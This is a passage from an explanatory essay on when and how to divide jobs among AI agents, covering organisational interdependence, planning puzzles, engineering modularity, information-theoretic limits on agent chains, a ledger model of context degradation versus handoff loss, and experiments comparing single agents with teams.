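
How closely an orchestrator has to follow the parts of a job depends on what passes between them. The organisation theorist James Thompson, who wanted managers to group people whose tasks depend on each other, described three forms of interdependence in *Organizations in Action* (1967). Victor and Blackburn's *Interdependence* (1987) defines them by the flow of work between units, which can be people, teams or departments.

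- *Pooled*: no work passes between the units, and each adds its own share to the result. For example, three volunteers write pages for the conference website about hotels, restaurants and trains.
- *Sequential*: one unit's output is the next unit's input. Reviewers choose the talks, an editor arranges them in a programme, and a printer prints it.
- *Reciprocal*: each unit's output comes back to it through the others. The conference hall and the number of sessions are tied in this way, since each limits the other.

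*Reducing Uncertainty* (Kamps and Pólos, 1999) lists a commercial bank, an assembly line and a hospital as the organisations that Thompson treated as typical. Hospital work is reciprocal because each treatment depends on how the patient responded to the last one.

| Form | What coordinates the units | How the organisation judges a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Standard rules | Whether it keeps to the rules |
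| Sequential | A plan or schedule | Whether it fills its quota |
| Reciprocal | Mutual adjustment, as each unit reacts to news from the others | How much confidence the other units express in it |

The right-hand column comes from Thompson's propositions, which *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists in full. It applies when nobody completely understands what produces good results. The work in the last entry is hard to split into bounded subtasks because the owner can't check each part separately. An owner can check a page about hotels against a rule and a print run against a schedule, but has no such check for one worker's half of a decision while two workers are still adjusting to each other.

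Thompson expected sensible organisations to group reciprocally dependent people first, in small local groups with some autonomy. They would next group people whose work is sequential, and then people with similar jobs. For AI systems, this would mean giving all reciprocally dependent work to one worker, even if the task becomes large.

Victor and Blackburn object that Thompson's scale only ranks the three forms. It can't tell a manager whether three pooled ties matter more than one reciprocal tie. They propose an index of how much one unit's results depend on another:

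dependence = (F² + B²) / (R² + F² + B²)

R is the effect of the unit's own action on its results, F is the effect of the other unit's action, and B is the effect of matching the other unit's action. In the article's example, a sales manager gains five points if the credit manager approves an order, whatever the sales manager does, so the sales manager's dependence is 1. The credit manager loses four points by approving a risky customer but gains two by agreeing with the sales manager, so the credit manager's dependence is 4/20, or 0.2. (The article's figure of 0.33 leaves out the squares.) The index allows comparisons that Thompson's scale doesn't, but someone must first put numbers on the outcomes.

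Work becomes reciprocal for several reasons, which neither the scale nor the index identifies. Each has its own remedy, with its own drawbacks.

### Subgoals that undo each other

Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on A. A robot can move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. Its goals are to have A on B and B on C. The computer scientist Gerald Sussman used this puzzle, now called the Sussman anomaly, to show why AI systems need sophisticated planning methods (Futility Closet, *The Sussman Anomaly*, 2024).

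The obvious way to divide the job is to achieve one goal and then the other. Both orders lead to trouble:

| Move | Starting with A on B | Starting with B on C | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B | B to the table, undoing the first goal | B onto C |
| 3 | A to the table, undoing the first goal | C to the table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | B onto C | |
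| 5 | A onto B | A onto B | |

In the first column, the robot can't lift B because A is now on it. In the second, A is at the bottom of a stack of three. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois cite the puzzle as a famous example of how strictly hierarchical planning can fail.

The shortest plan also puts B on C before A on B, but it moves C out of the way first. A worker whose whole assignment is "put B on C" has no reason to move C, because B can already go straight onto it. That single move would meet the specification exactly but leave the job further from completion than before.

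The computer scientist Richard Korf called subgoals *serialisable* if a solver can achieve them in some order without ever undoing one. Simon and Allen Newell's General Problem Solver, an early AI program, needed subgoals of this kind. The usual ways of solving a Rubik's cube don't provide them, because the player has to disturb finished sections for a few moves and then restore them. Someone who checked the cube during those moves would think the player was making it worse.

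Undoing may be less common than these examples suggest. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner found that in many kinds of standard test problem for planning programs, a single goal is provably easy to reach, and that a simple search could also split combined goals into a workable series. But a program can take back a move without loss, whereas a society that cancels a hall booking loses its deposit.

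The remedy is to reorder the subtasks and, where necessary, add one. If the orchestrator assigns "C on the table", then "B on C", then "A on B", three workers can build the tower without knowing they are building one. But an orchestrator who knows that the first subtask is necessary has already solved the puzzle.

Another option is to leave the order open and insert steps later. Arizona State University's *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* defines two subgoals as trivially serialisable for a given kind of plan if every such plan for one can be extended into a plan for both. Subgoals meet this condition more often when plans fix less in advance, but those plans take more effort to handle. The society could similarly reserve a hall for two possible weeks while it waits for the speakers to reply. It would pay for the extra week, and someone would have to keep track of everything still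 undecided.

### Side effects that cross every boundary

In *Physical Limits to Modularity*, the engineer Daniel Whitney (2002) explains why he disagreed with advice to design complex machines the way others designed computer chips. Sponsors at the US defence research agency DARPA had urged him and his colleagues around 1990 to "get smart" and adopt that approach. Its appeal was that about 300 people could bring a microprocessor with three million parts into production in three years, while a car with 10,000 parts took 750 to 1,500 people about four years.

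Chips process signals, and the power that carries a signal is tiny and unimportant in itself. In Whitney's example, a chip treats anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as 0 and anything from 4.5 to 5 volts as 5, so small errors disappear at each step. An engine's purpose is to produce power. Its vibration, heat and friction can involve about as much power as its main function, and designers can't remove them. A jet engine's rotor will explode unless it is balanced to within about 0.01 percent.

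Parts that carry power also affect the parts that drive them, which Whitney calls back-loading. A propeller, for example, pushes back on the turbine that turns it. A logic element draws almost no power from the element before it, so it behaves the same in a system with millions of others as it did on the test bench, and designers can test it once, put it in a library and reuse it. To isolate a turbine from its propeller to the same degree, Whitney says, engineers would need a turbine the size of a house and a propeller the size of a small cooling fan.

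Finally, machine designers make one part do several jobs to save weight and space. The case of a car's automatic transmission carries the driving load, holds the fluid, dampens noise, keeps the gears in position and supports the output shafts. Giving each job to a separate part would make the transmission too heavy and bulky, so designers can't split these jobs among separate teams.

In *Tradeoff Between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005) took apart two pairs of products to see whether limits on weight, size and power have this effect.

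| Product | Functions per component | Share of possible links between modules that exist |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 4.43 | 0.03 |
| Laptop | 6.00 | 0.15 |
| Desk phone | 4.07 | 0.13 |
| Mobile phone | 4.64 | 0.25 |

In both pairs, the portable product's components do more jobs and its modules have more connections between them. Two pairs from around 2000 are a small sample, but a third measure showed the same pattern.

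Hölttä and colleagues also use aircraft to illustrate how giving each function its own part can reduce efficiency. A conventional airliner has wings for lift, a tube for passengers and a tail for control. Boeing projected that a design blending all three into one body would burn 32% less fuel per seat. That figure comes from a design study, and only part of the saving is due to sharing functions, because the blended aircraft also has a different shape.

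The usual remedy is to add a safety margin by making each part strong enough to withstand whatever its neighbours do. This is easy in electronics. The pins that connect a disk drive are much stronger than the signals require, because they have to survive being plugged in, and the spare strength lets manufacturers standardise them. But in an engine or aircraft, every margin adds weight that other parts have to carry.

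Chips have since become more like machines, in that their physical effects are harder to treat separately. Whitney had already noted that packing hot components together causes problems that no component has alone. Synopsys' *Silicon Meets Reality* describes electrical, thermal and structural behaviour in advanced chips as "no longer separable". Synopsys sells software for this problem, so it has reason to stress it. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mechanical Meets Electrical*, Larry Williams of the simulation company Ansys says that "someone near the top has to worry about the entire system."

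Whitney's argument applies to much of engineering, one of the services Drexler expected AI systems to provide. It doesn't apply to most desk work, because text and code carry no significant power.

### Properties that no part owns

Some requirements apply only to the finished whole. For example, an aircraft can be overweight even if no single component is, and a report can contradict itself even if each chapter is consistent.

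A team of up to 500 people at Intel split into groups to design the Itanium processor, with each group designing one module, according to a press account quoted in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*. In mid-1996, a manager put the modules together for the first time and found that the chip was too big to make economically. The team tried to shrink the modules, but they kept growing as the groups refined them. Intel eventually solved the problem by adopting a new manufacturing process that shrank every wire and transistor.

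The standard remedy is a budget. Weight and area add up, so an orchestrator can give each part a share and check it separately. But separate budgets waste slack. Suppose a machine has ten parts, and the final weight of each has a standard deviation of 1 kg. If every team keeps a margin of two standard deviations, the machine carries 20 kg of slack. If the errors are independent, a single reserve for the whole machine needs only 2 × √10, or about 6.3 kg, to give the same confidence about the total. The reserve can be smaller because parts that turn out lighter than expected offset heavier ones.

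A shared reserve needs someone to manage it. Each team will say it needs the extra weight, and the manager has to know enough about the parts to tell which team is right. Budgets also stop working when the limits are tight. SigCon's *When Everything Matters* describes how the designers of power, cooling, hardware and software each used to have their own budget and margin. In a tightly packed product, one more chip might block the airflow to others or overload the power supply, so a single decision uses up several budgets at once.

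Security can't be budgeted team by team, the way weight can be budgeted part by part, because practices that are harmless separately can be unsafe together. Suppose the conference help desk resets an account's password for anyone who gives the matching badge number, and the publicity team posts photographs in which the badge numbers are readable. A stranger could then get into any account, even though neither team did anything insecure by itself.

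A consistent argument is also hard to divide. A report with ten chapters has 45 pairs of chapters that might contradict each other, and some contradictions appear only when a reader combines three or more. Shared definitions help, but they can't cover claims that nobody has made yet. Usually an editor reads everything and has the authority to change any chapter. That works well, but the editor has to understand the whole argument, as Ngo said he had to in order to write his essay. A security reviewer also has to understand the whole system to imagine how an attacker might combine its parts.

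### Ties that only the work reveals

The remedies so far assume that somebody knows how the tasks depend on each other. Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020), in *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*, argue that this was reasonable for the predictable work that organisation theorists studied in the mid-twentieth century, but that people now often don't fully know these dependencies until they do the tasks.

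Research is hard to cut into separate tasks because its results can reveal dependencies that nobody could have written into the original assignments. Suppose one group recruits patients for a sleep study while another designs a wristband to record their sleep. The first week's data show that older patients take the band off because it gets warm. The designers now have to change the band, the recruiters may have to change whom they enrol, and the scientists may have to change the research question.

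Intel's engineers had a similar experience after they solved the size problem. A chip's speed depends on its slowest signals, so they found those and sped them up with slight changes. Many of the changes upset the timing of signals elsewhere, so other groups had to redo their modules. A change to one module could affect the work of several hundred people.

Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal's *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* simulates what happens when designers guess wrongly about which decisions are tied together. In the main version, a firm makes 30 on-off decisions whose true structure is five modules of six, with strong ties inside the modules and a few weak ties between them. Each decision contributes a random score between 0 and 1 that depends on its own setting and the settings of the decisions it is tied to. The firm's performance is the average of the 30 scores, so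 a random starting point gives about 0.5.

The designers don't know the real structure. They divide the 30 decisions into equal groups and give each group to a team. In every round, each team picks one of its decisions at random and switches it if that raises the average score of its own group. All the teams act at the same time. Ethiraj and Levinthal averaged the results over 100 runs.

| Number of teams | Performance after 100 rounds |
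|---|---|
| 1 | 0.663, still rising slowly |
| 3 | Not significantly different from five teams |
| 5, matching the real structure | 0.680 |
| 6 | Not significantly different from five teams |
| 10 or 15 | Significantly worse than five teams |
| 30 | Moves up and down between 0.565 and 0.575 |

With 30 teams, the firm stops improving after about ten rounds. A simpler case with two teams, each controlling one switch, shows why. The first team's part scores 9 if the switches match and 5 if they don't. The second team's part scores 5 if they match and 6 if they don't. Matching is better for the firm, with a total of 14 against 11. But whenever the switches match, the second team flips its own to gain one point, and then the first team flips its own to gain four. They can repeat this forever, because each team sees its score rise every time it flips. A single team in charge of both switches would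 leave them matched.

Dividing the work too little does less harm. A single team improves more slowly because it tries only one change per round, while five teams try five. After 1,000 rounds, however, the single team reached 0.685, slightly above where the five teams had settled. In this model, the right division speeds up the work but doesn't improve the final result.

Ethiraj and Levinthal also let firms copy each other's best modules. Five teams then reached a performance of 0.718. On average, each extra team lowered performance by 0.0075 and each missing team lowered it by 0.0059. These penalties are fairly close, but designers can have up to 25 extra teams and at most four missing ones. Very fine division was safer only when firms did nothing but copy, which Ethiraj and Levinthal consider rare. They conclude that designers who don't know the real structure should prefer larger modules.

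The simulations provide less evidence about cuts in the wrong places. The six-team version splits every one of the five real modules, yet does about as well as the correct division. But the designers always grouped neighbouring decisions, so most of each real module usually stayed together. The simulations did not test a division like the one in Chacón Sartori's experiment, where two AI agents wrote alternate methods of the same class and the results suffered far more.

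The simulated teams are also unusually isolated. They never talk, and nobody tests the whole firm before accepting a change. An orchestrator could keep the two teams from endlessly flipping their switches by rejecting any change that lowered overall performance. But it would have to test the whole system for every change, and many kinds of work have no quick way to do that.

A prototype is the remedy for ties that nobody knows about. One person or a small group builds a rough version of the whole thing, notes which decisions affect which, and then divides the work. This takes time, and whoever builds the prototype has to work on the whole job at once. A prototype can also mislead, as Intel's first complete layout did because it used rough versions of modules that later grew. Building several complete versions would reveal more, but Itanium cost an estimated $5 billion, and Intel and its partner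 Hewlett-Packard committed to one design.

### A test for a piece of work

In the lecture *Constraints*, Whitney (2011) describes an ideal modular system, in which each function belongs to about one module and modules interact only in ways designers defined in advance. Little real work meets this standard, but before dividing a job, its owner can ask five questions to find out how far it falls short.

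1. Is there an order in which workers can finish the parts without reopening any of them?
2. What do the parts share that the specifications leave out, such as space, money, heat or a reader's patience, and what would it cost to give each part twice as much as it needs?
3. Which requirements could the whole fail even if every part passed? Do those requirements add up, like weight, or depend on combinations, like security?
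4. Has anyone finished a job like this before, and what surprised them when they joined the parts?
5. How many other parts does each part affect, and how much could each tie matter?

The last question is important because weak ties accumulate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, calculated what an orchestrator can count on when AI workers each improve their own part until they have little left to gain. If L is the total value of the parts at their separate best, the expected value of the whole is at least

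L − 2.5 × N × d × κ

where N is the number of workers, d is the largest number of others that any worker's part is tied to, and κ is the most that one tie can add or take away. Suppose ten workers' parts are worth 100 in total and each tie matters by at most 1. If each part has two ties, the whole is worth at least 50. If each has four, the guarantee falls to zero. This is a worst case, and the actual result will usually be much better, but the formula shows that an owner can improve the guarantee by using fewer workers as well as by weakening the ties.

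Suppose the society has two more jobs. One is translating 40 abstracts into French. The abstracts can be translated in any order and share little except technical vocabulary, and the translators have done similar work before, so a glossary and 40 separate tasks should be enough. The other job is applying for a grant to pay for the conference. The budget depends on the plan, the plan depends on what the funder wants, and the reviewers will judge whether the whole case is convincing. The society should give the application to one worker, who will need to know which parts of the conference the society would give up if the funder offered only half the money.

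## When dividing a task among AI agents should help: the theory

One worker who writes a whole grant application can use everything they have read about the funder, the plan and the budget. If three workers write it in turn, each later worker has only what the previous one passed on. Theorists disagree about whether AI agents do better alone or in such a chain. The disagreement is mostly about how well a language model uses its *context*, the text it can read as it works, which includes its instructions, its documents and the record of its own earlier steps.

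### Why one agent should do at least as well

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base the case against dividing on the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M a summary that an agent writes from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is *mutual information*, the amount that one thing reveals about another. A summary can leave out information about the answer but can't add any, because its writer had nothing except C to work from.

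Suppose the right hall for the conference is one of four equally likely candidates, and the managers' emails show which one it is. The emails hold two bits of information about the answer. If an agent reads them and passes on only "one of the two near the station", the note holds one bit, and the next agent can't do better than guess between those two.

Tran and Kiela use this to show that the lowest error rate possible with the full context is no higher than the lowest possible with the summary. An agent with the full context could always write the same summary, ignore everything else and do what the second agent would have done.

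Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a similar result for any network of agents whose messages never loop back. No such network can beat one ideal decision maker who sees all the evidence that reaches any of the agents. They also show how losses add up along a chain. If H is what one agent has and M is what it passes on, the loss at that step is I(Y; H | M), the information about the answer Y that H holds and M lacks. This assumes that the agents state probabilities and are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave the true answer. In the hall example, the first note loses one bit. If the next agent writes only "somewhere in town", it loses the other bit, and no later agent can recover either.

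Their demonstration used multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4.1-mini got 90.7% right when it saw the question, but the last agent in a chain of five got only 22.5% right, which is worse than guessing. The test was harsh, since the first agent was told not to answer and the later ones never saw the question. In a smaller comparison of three-agent chains, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 75.2% when agents passed on a probability for each option instead of prose. The loss therefore depends heavily on what the message preserves, as well as on how many agents pass it along.

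### What the theorems assume

The most important assumption is that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, points out that the information argument covers ideal readers, not real models. A real model often improves when it does more computation on the same evidence, and exchanging messages is one way to do more. So the theorems don't settle whether a team or a single agent will do better with the same number of tokens.

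The single agent must also have all the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example in which three agents each see one random bit and must determine whether the number of ones is odd. One or two agents can only guess, but all three together can work it out. A single agent with all three bits could too, so the example supports communication between agents that are already separated, but doesn't justify separating them. If an owner withholds some information from each AI system for safety, the systems are in the same position as the three agents, and the quality of their work depends on the messages they exchange.

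New evidence from outside also changes the comparison between a team and a single agent. According to Ao and colleagues, an agent can raise the limit on what is achievable by running a test or consulting a database, but not by rereading its own conclusions. This gives a team an advantage only if the single agent can't get the same evidence.

Finally, the theorems concern the quality of the result, so they don't count the time that a team saves by working in parallel.

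Tran and Kiela tested the assumption that context is used perfectly by damaging the context. They gave the model Qwen3-30B questions that need several facts, and replaced some of the tokens with random ones. With 30% replaced, a single agent did better than a chain of agents, but with 70% replaced, the chain did clearly better. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, the single agent still did better. This shows that a chain can outperform a single agent when the context is damaged enough, but random tokens don't closely resemble what fills an agent's context during a long job.

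A team that repeats a task is also different from a team that divides it. In 2025, Bohan Tang and colleagues proved that a team's relative advantage grows without limit as tasks get longer, in a model where several agents try every step independently and a selector picks the right answer. The theorem is therefore about the benefit of extra attempts when the compute they use isn't counted. In the published comparisons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed, teams beat a single agent's single attempt 123 times, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts.

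### Why a fresh agent can beat a burdened one

The case for dividing a task starts from evidence that models make more errors as their context fills. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) tested four leading open models on long searches and found that they gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before their context was full. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), the scores of two newer models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, also fell as the number of steps grew.

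If each piece of a job has its own context, no single context has to hold the whole record. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) describes this as encapsulation, in which the main agent sees only the result of each piece. This is close to Parnas's information hiding, but the purpose here is to limit how much the model has to attend to. In *RobotUse* (2026), for example, a system whose subagents reported back succeeded in 45.0% of trials, compared with 40.8% when one agent did everything in a single conversation.

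The evidence is mixed. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, most of them small or old by current standards, and concluded that agents fail more on long tasks because there are more steps, not because the context is longer. If every step succeeds with the same probability r, then all H steps succeed with probability rᴴ, and a fresh agent has no advantage. When Mittal shortened the history the models could see, success fell faster.

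However, accuracy per step in Mittal's long runs dropped from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, so the steps were not equally reliable. Shortening the history also removed the models' earlier reasoning, which is a drawback of poor summaries and doesn't show that a long record is harmless. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) suggests that a good summary can prevent some errors. Interruptions made a model lose track of a running total, but it made no counting errors when an exact reminder of the total came before each message.

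The measured effect of a long context also depends on what counts as an error. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) gave a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. At the longest length, it got about 6% of the problems wrong, almost the same as with no extra text. But it left out the required answer line in 25.5% of responses, compared with none when there was no extra text. A person checking only the arithmetic would have noticed little change, but a program looking for the answer line would have rejected about a quarter of the responses.

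### The ledger example

In October 2026 Anchan and Sen combined the two arguments in one model. The model penalizes a single agent as its context grows, and a divided system each time one agent hands over to another. The *handoff loss* is the success lost when an agent passes on a summary or specification instead of all the information it has.

Suppose a step fails with probability ε when the context is c tokens long. Anchan and Sen work with

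g(c) = −ln(1 − ε)

because multiplying the chances that each step succeeds is then the same as adding up the values of g. If the total is G, the whole task succeeds with probability e⁻ᴳ. For small values, g is almost the same as the failure rate, so 0.01 means about 1%. The model assumes that steps fail independently and that one failure ruins the task.

Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The numbers are illustrative:

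- g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c.
- The instructions take 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400.
- In the divided system, each agent handles five transactions and then writes a 300-token summary for the next.
- Each handoff adds h = 0.02 to the total, which multiplies the chance of success by about 0.98.

At step t, the single agent has 1,000 + 400t tokens of context, so g is 0.007 + 0.002t. Its chance of failure is about 1% on the first transaction, 5% on the twentieth and 19% on the hundredth. Over 20 transactions the total is

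20 × 0.007 + 0.002 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 0.14 + 0.42 = 0.56

and the chance of success is 57%.

In the divided system, the first agent's five steps add up to 5 × 0.007 + 0.002 × 15 = 0.065. Every later agent also carries the summary, which adds 0.0015 to each of its steps, so its five steps add up to 0.0725. With the handoff, that makes 0.0925. Four agents make three handoffs, so the total is

0.065 + 3 × 0.0925 = 0.3425

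and the chance of success is 71%.

For 100 transactions, the single agent's total is 0.7 + 0.002 × 5,050 = 10.8, which leaves a chance of about 0.002%. With twenty agents, the total is 0.065 + 19 × 0.0925 = 1.8225, and the chance is about 16%.

Now suppose the transactions depend on each other more tightly, so the summaries leave out more of what the next agent needs. If h is 0.2, each handoff multiplies the chance of success by 0.82. At 20 transactions, the divided system's total rises to 0.065 + 3 × 0.2725 = 0.8825, and its chance of success drops to 41%, well below the single agent's.

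| Transactions | One agent | Divided, h = 0.02 | Divided, h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% | 71% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 41% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 41% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% | 0.5% |

Dividing the task helps from eight transactions onwards with the smaller handoff loss, but only from 44 with the larger one. With enough transactions, the divided system always does better, because the single agent's total loss for L transactions is 0.008L + 0.001L², and the squared term eventually outgrows any fixed loss per handoff.

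If g didn't rise with c, there would be no squared term. Anchan and Sen prove that the single agent would then do at least as well as multiple agents at every length, however they divided the work. Tran and Kiela reached the same conclusion by assuming perfect use of context. The theorems on the two sides don't contradict each other, because they describe models with different error curves.

### How large the pieces should be

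The same sums show how many steps to give each agent. If λ is the slope of g and k is the number of tokens that each step adds, the best number for a long task is about

m = √(2h / λk)

For the ledger this is √(0.04 / 0.002), or about 4.5 transactions. With the larger handoff loss it is about 14. These are the chances of completing 100 transactions with pieces of different sizes:

| Transactions per agent | h = 0.02 | h = 0.2 |
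|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | almost 0 |
| 5 | 16% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 12% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 100 (one agent) | 0.002% | 0.002% |

This agrees with the advice to give tightly connected work to one worker even when the task becomes large. But the best piece size grows only with the square root of the handoff loss, so if the loss is ten times as large, the best pieces are about three times as long.

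Splitting a task into very small pieces works only if each handoff loses almost nothing. With a million steps and one agent per step, h would have to be around one in a million. Anchan and Sen cite a 2025 experiment by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues that managed this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Each agent passed on the position of every disk, which is all the next move depends on, but few jobs have a state that anyone can write down so completely.

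Longer summaries can reduce the handoff loss, but they also add to the next agent's context. In the model, the best length is the point at which the benefit of one more token equals the harm from the added context. Experiments in *TeamGym* (2026) roughly fit this pattern. Success rose from 55.3% to 78.6% as the limit on messages between agents went from 32 to 128 tokens, and didn't improve further at 256.

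### Testing the model

Anchan and Sen then measured the error curve and the handoff loss for gpt-oss-20b on generated ledgers. Some transactions released or reversed one from three to twelve steps earlier and gave only its reference number, so an agent needed the history or a good note to find the amount. The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with over 36,000, a much steeper rise than in the example.

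They calculated from these measurements that dividing the work into five-step pieces should start to help at 10 transactions. They also calculated how often each system should succeed and compared these predictions with the results of runs on 100 ledgers of each length.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Divided, predicted | Divided, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
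| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These figures leave out percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong. The divided system also reached the exact final balance more often at every length.

The predictions are good for such a simple model, but the evidence comes from one small AI model on one task. Anchan and Sen tested no ledgers with close to 10 transactions, so they confirmed that the divided system does better on longer ledgers but did not show that the single agent does better on shorter ones. Their estimate of the break-even length was also imprecise, ranging from 6 to 27 transactions. They settled the details of the analysis after finishing all the runs, which makes this a weaker test than a forecast published in advance.

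The task was also easy to divide. Anchan and Sen told each outgoing agent to record the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions. No transaction referred back more than twelve steps, so these instructions covered everything a later agent could need. The measured handoff loss of about 0.036 therefore applies to work whose dependencies somebody already knew. Intel's engineers and the designers of the sleep study had no such list of dependencies, and a note that omits an unknown one could cause a much larger loss.

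### What better models change

Anchan and Sen predict that the break-even length will increase as models get better at using long contexts. Suppose a new model's errors rise only a tenth as fast with context, so that g(c) = 0.002 + 0.0000005c, and everything else in the ledger example stays the same.

| | One agent | Divided, h = 0.02 | Divided, h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 20 transactions | 57% | 71% | 41% |
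| New model, 20 transactions | 91% | 88% | 51% |
| Old model, 100 transactions | 0.002% | 16% | 0.5% |
| New model, 100 transactions | 28% | 49% | 1.6% |

With the smaller handoff loss, dividing the task now helps only at 44 or more transactions, instead of eight. Making the curve ten times flatter raises the break-even length as much as making the handoff loss ten times larger, because that length depends only on the ratio between them. The best piece size grows from about 4.5 transactions to 14.

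A better model may also write better summaries. If the handoff loss fell to a tenth as well, the break-even length would stay at eight transactions. But at 20 transactions the divided system would succeed 93% of the time and the single agent 91%, so dividing would gain two percentage points instead of fourteen. Either way, firms would have less reason to divide jobs of this length for the sake of quality. They might still divide much longer ones, and people tend to give better models longer jobs. Some models may already have quite flat curves on certain tasks. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used a chain of 196 dependent steps that calculates a standard checksum to argue against pessimism about long contexts.

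Drexler's safety argument for bounded tasks doesn't depend on the error curve, but as the performance reason for small tasks weakens, owners who want them for safety have to accept worse results. With the new model and 20 transactions, dividing the work lowers the success rate by three percentage points if the work is easy to hand over, and by 40 if it is tightly connected. A firm might accept the smaller loss voluntarily, but competition would make the larger one hard to accept.

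Even where dividing improves results, it doesn't have to produce bounded subtasks. Anchan and Sen note that a single agent can get the same benefit by summarising its own history and continuing with a clean context. Such an agent works in short stretches but pursues the whole job throughout. Their model also gives the same result whether or not the five-step agents know what the ledger is for. If explaining the goal in each note helps the next agent fill in what the note leaves out, the handoff loss falls, and a firm that cares only about results will tell every agent the goal.

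## Experiments with divided work by AI agents

Anchan and Sen's model predicts that dividing a job helps when the job is long and easy to hand over, and hurts when it is short or its parts are tightly connected. Several groups have compared one agent with a team on the same work, and others have divided very large jobs to see whether the parts would fit together. The results range from a million steps completed without an error to teams that lost most of what one agent could do alone.

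### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. The 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark.

- In an *independent* team, the agents never communicate, and a final step puts their outputs together without comparing them.
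- In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks what comes back.
- In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate with each other in rounds.
- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and also allows some direct messages between workers.

All the arrangements had the same tools and the same total reasoning budget, so each member of a team could reason less than the single agent. The table shows the single agent's success rate and how much higher or lower two of the teams scored relative to it.

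| Tasks | One agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 software tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Work at a computer terminal | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

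The 80.8% gain was a rise in success from 34.9% to 63.1%. Decentralised teams did 9.2% better than a single agent on web research and 5.6% better on office tasks. Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%.

The records of individual runs show where the two extremes come from. On a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news and then the company's filings, without getting far in either. A centralised team gave news and regulation to one agent, filings to another and the effect on operations to a third, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, making a wall from a stone called diorite takes three steps: look up the recipe, put six blocks on the grid, and craft the wall. The team had one agent research the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did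 anything useful.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams fail at Minecraft because each step depends on the one before. Their example also suggests a simpler reason, that the job was too small to be worth dividing. Centralised teams took an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and because the budget was fixed, the extra turns left less of it for the work.

Their most reliable statistical result is that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If that holds, teams will help on fewer tasks as models improve. But there were exceptions in both directions. Single agents scored well above the threshold on office tasks, and debate still helped a little. They scored below it on terminal tasks, where using an orchestrator led to a fifth fewer successes. The terminal and software benchmarks also used only 20 tasks per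 combination, so a single score could be off by 20 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that the teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

They also mixed strong and weak models in the same team on the web research tasks. In all three model families, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. This fits Drexler's suggestion that an orchestrating model could have few capabilities of its own. However, the result comes from one benchmark, and centralised teams with mixed models generally scored below those with only strong models.

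### Cutting at bridge edges

Even within a category of work such as financial analysis or Minecraft, most jobs contain some parts that separate easily and others that don't. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, looked for places within a single run where dividing the work does little harm. They draw the run as a graph with a point for each step. An edge connects an earlier step to a later one if the later step would go wrong without the earlier one's result. A *bridge edge* is an edge whose removal splits the graph into two separate pieces.

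Suppose an agent takes six steps to arrange the conference lunch:

1. Read the speakers' replies.
2. Check which of their free days the hall has open.
3. Fix the date, using both.
4. Ask the caterers for a quote for that date.
5. Choose a menu from the quote.
6. Place the order, using the quote and the menu.

Only one edge, from step 3 to step 4, connects the first three steps to the last three, so it is a bridge. One agent can set the date and another can order lunch, and the second agent needs to know only the date.

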